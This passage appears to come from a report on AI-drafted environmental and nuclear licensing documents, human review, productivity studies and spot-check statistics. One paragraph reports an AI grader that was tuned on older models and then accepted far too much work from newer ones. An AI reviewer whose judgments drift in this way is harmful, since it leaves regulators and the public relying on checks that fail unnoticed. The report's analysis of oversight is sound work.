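
In a May 2026 survey by METR, 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts that the effect is that large. Neither study focused on practising engineers, who may check AI output more because they can lose a licence, or less because of client deadlines.

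### Environmental reviews

The US Interior Department has adopted AI for some environmental reviews, provided a person stays involved. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's order on AI directed staff to keep "oversight and accountability" and required a "human-in-the-loop", according to *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, a guide for companies by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

The phrase does not specify what the person has to do. An official could meet the condition just by reading the finished draft, but would probably not notice a description of the wrong wetland unless they checked the draft's claims about wetlands against the field survey.

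Reviewers are also short of time. Beveridge & Diamond points out that agencies are cutting staff while the administration presses for faster reviews. If AI doubles the number of drafts and the number of biologists stays the same, biologists will have half as much time for each draft. Agencies already receive faulty AI-generated documents, as Schramm reported.

Opponents of a project have a strong reason to look for errors because they can challenge the agency's decision in court. Beveridge & Diamond says it is unclear how far judges will defer to decisions that relied on AI, and it advises companies to make sure the official record explains the human decisions well enough to survive judicial review. But a lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to find an error, and it will not happen if nobody opposes the project.

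### Nuclear licensing

Nuclear licensing is a harder case because a small mistake in a safety analysis could contribute to a serious accident. It also involves long documents and tight deadlines. The United States now allows at most 18 months to license a commercial reactor design, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025).

In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory (2025) and Microsoft announced a tool that would draft the engineering and safety analysis reports for a reactor licence application. The tool would assemble the reports from existing documents, without doing any analysis, and leave them for "subsequent human verification", so people would first review the text after it was drafted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would then review it again when deciding whether the reactor is safe enough to license.

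The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) describes a test of a similar tool from the company Everstar. The tool converted an existing safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor, written for the department's own approval process, into the equivalent sections of an NRC application. It produced 208 pages in one day, a task that usually takes a team four to six weeks.

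An expert then checked the document for accuracy, consistency and missing information. The department praised the document's quality but did not publish the number of errors or how long the expert took. The comparison of one day with four to six weeks therefore leaves out the time spent on review.

The department sums up its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate", but comparing a document with its sources and with NRC guidance is verification. Validation would require evidence that the reactor behaves as the document describes.

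The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argues that such tools rest on a misunderstanding of what licensing is for. Its *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes licensing as a process that lasts for the whole life of a plant, from choosing a site to decommissioning. Throughout, the operator has to show that it understands the hazards and controls them. The licensing documents record the operator's reasoning. If software writes them, a company could have a complete application without the understanding it is supposed to demonstrate.

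Guerra and Khlaaf do not think a later review solves the problem. They expect automation bias to hide subtle errors even from experts, and predict that a review careful enough to overcome it would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. They also cite NASA researchers who found no studies of how automating safety arguments affects the people supervising the work, and warned that such automation could "set the human up to fail".

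One of Guerra and Khlaaf's examples comes from Microsoft's proposal, in which a user asks a model to describe an image of an intake well from a plant's renewal application. They point out that anyone qualified to work on the application would already know what the image showed.

The AI Now Institute argues in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* that the federal government should prohibit generative AI in nuclear permitting. According to the institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, both researchers support nuclear power itself, and Guerra credits its safety partly to the time people spend on licensing.

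The argument about understanding is stronger than the prediction about time, and it matches the reason engineers must be in responsible charge of work they seal. The prediction relies on a METR trial from early 2025 in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 19%.

METR has since tried to update that result, but in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider their newer data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Some of the accuracy figures in *Fission for Algorithms* are also for older models such as GPT-4o.

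The Energy Department answers that experts stay involved and that the tool identified gaps in its own information. This addresses accuracy but not the engineers' understanding. A better answer is to limit what the tool does. If engineers analyse the hazards themselves and use AI only to rearrange their text, they do the thinking before the tool starts. Idaho National Laboratory described its tool in roughly these terms. But Khlaaf has since criticised Energy Department slides that, in her reading, include "the elimination of human intervention", according to the AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*.

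Even rearranging text can require judgement. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) describes an October 2026 rule that lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and they remain responsible for meeting the NRC's requirements.

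Suppose a tool copies an earthquake assumption from the demonstration site into an application for a plant hundreds of kilometres away. The number would match its source, and the document would be consistent throughout. To find the error, a reviewer would need to know that the ground at the new site is different.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is also using AI, which is shortening its reviews, according to Graham's *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (2026). The NRC expects a large increase in applications for advanced reactors, and *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, calls for it to assess its workforce needs better. If the applicant and the regulator rely on similar models, both could miss the same error.

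Planned additions to the tool used in the 208-page test include an agent that reviews documents against NRC guidance and a system that scores confidence in the tool's work. AI graders can become unreliable when the model they grade improves. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to accept older models' work as often as people did, 3.3% of the time. The judge then accepted far too much of the work of two newer models. An agency using an AI reviewer would need to compare its judgments with those of human experts again each time the drafting model changed.

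### When delegation saves time

A short calculation shows when delegation pays. Let H be the hours an engineer needs to do a job alone, b the hours to brief the agent, r the hours to review its work and p the probability that the engineer has to redo the job. Delegation saves time if

b + r + pH < H

The numbers here are only an illustration. Take a job of 10 hours, with 1 hour for the briefing and 3 for the review:

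| Chance of redoing the job | Expected hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | Saves 2 hours |
| 0.6 | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 | Breaks even |
| 0.7 | 1 + 3 + 7 = 11 | Loses 1 hour |

The formula assumes that the engineer starts from scratch when the agent fails. If the engineer can repair the agent's work instead, delegation is worthwhile more often.

It can also mislead managers. If an engineer skims the report for 15 minutes and approves everything, p is zero and the job appears to take only 1.25 hours. That looks far better on a timesheet than a careful review, but the errors go to the client.

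The cost of missed errors therefore belongs in the sum. Let q be the additional probability that a serious error reaches the client, compared with the engineer working alone, and C the hours it would cost to put right. The condition becomes

b + r + pH + qC < H

With a p of 0.4, delegation saved 2 hours. If C, the loss from a missed error, is 200 hours, an additional risk q of 1% cancels that saving. For an error that contaminates a town's drinking water, C would be so large that saving a few hours would justify almost no additional risk. But q can also be negative. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment did better with AI than without it, and an engineer who used an agent as a second checker might also do better.

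OpenAI made a similar calculation for GDPval, its set of professional tasks, by counting the time needed to review a model's work and to redo any that was not good enough.

Few real values of p are available. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. With a p of 0.5, the job in the example would take 9 hours, saving only one hour. The true saving could be larger, since some rejected changes may need only small repairs.

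Results can change quickly as models improve. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or about 1.8 times as fast.

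The pilot compares two AI models, so it does not show how much time either one saves over working without AI. Its task is also unusually easy to review, because anyone can time a script. A groundwater model is harder to review, since timing it would not show whether its carbon fraction is right.

The formula also helps to test AI Now's prediction about review time. In the 208-page test, H was 20 to 30 working days and the draft took one day. If H is 20 days and the chance of starting again is one in four, delegation saves time unless briefing and review together take more than 14 days. A review could take that long, but that would be slow for a document that mostly rearranges an existing one. Reviewing a new hazard analysis could take far longer, and the formula leaves out what the engineers would have learned by doing the analysis themselves.

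### The limit of spot checks

The easiest way to reduce r is to check only a sample. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a report makes 200 factual claims and 6 are wrong. An engineer picks 20 at random and recognises every error among them. The chance that the sample contains none of the six is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) × (175/195) ≈ 53%

More than half the time, the engineer would find nothing wrong. The engineer would need to check 78 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors, and 199 to have the same chance of finding all six.

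A random sample is more useful as a warning than as an assurance of accuracy. One error in a sample of 20 claims suggests roughly ten in a report of 200 claims, which is a good reason to check more of them or send the work back.

Checking every claim may take too long. At three minutes each, 200 claims would take 10 hours, as long as the whole job in the earlier example. But if only 15 of them determine the conclusion, an engineer could spend 12 minutes on each and finish in the three hours set aside for review. In the groundwater job, those 15 would include the carbon fraction, the speed of the water and the distance to the well.
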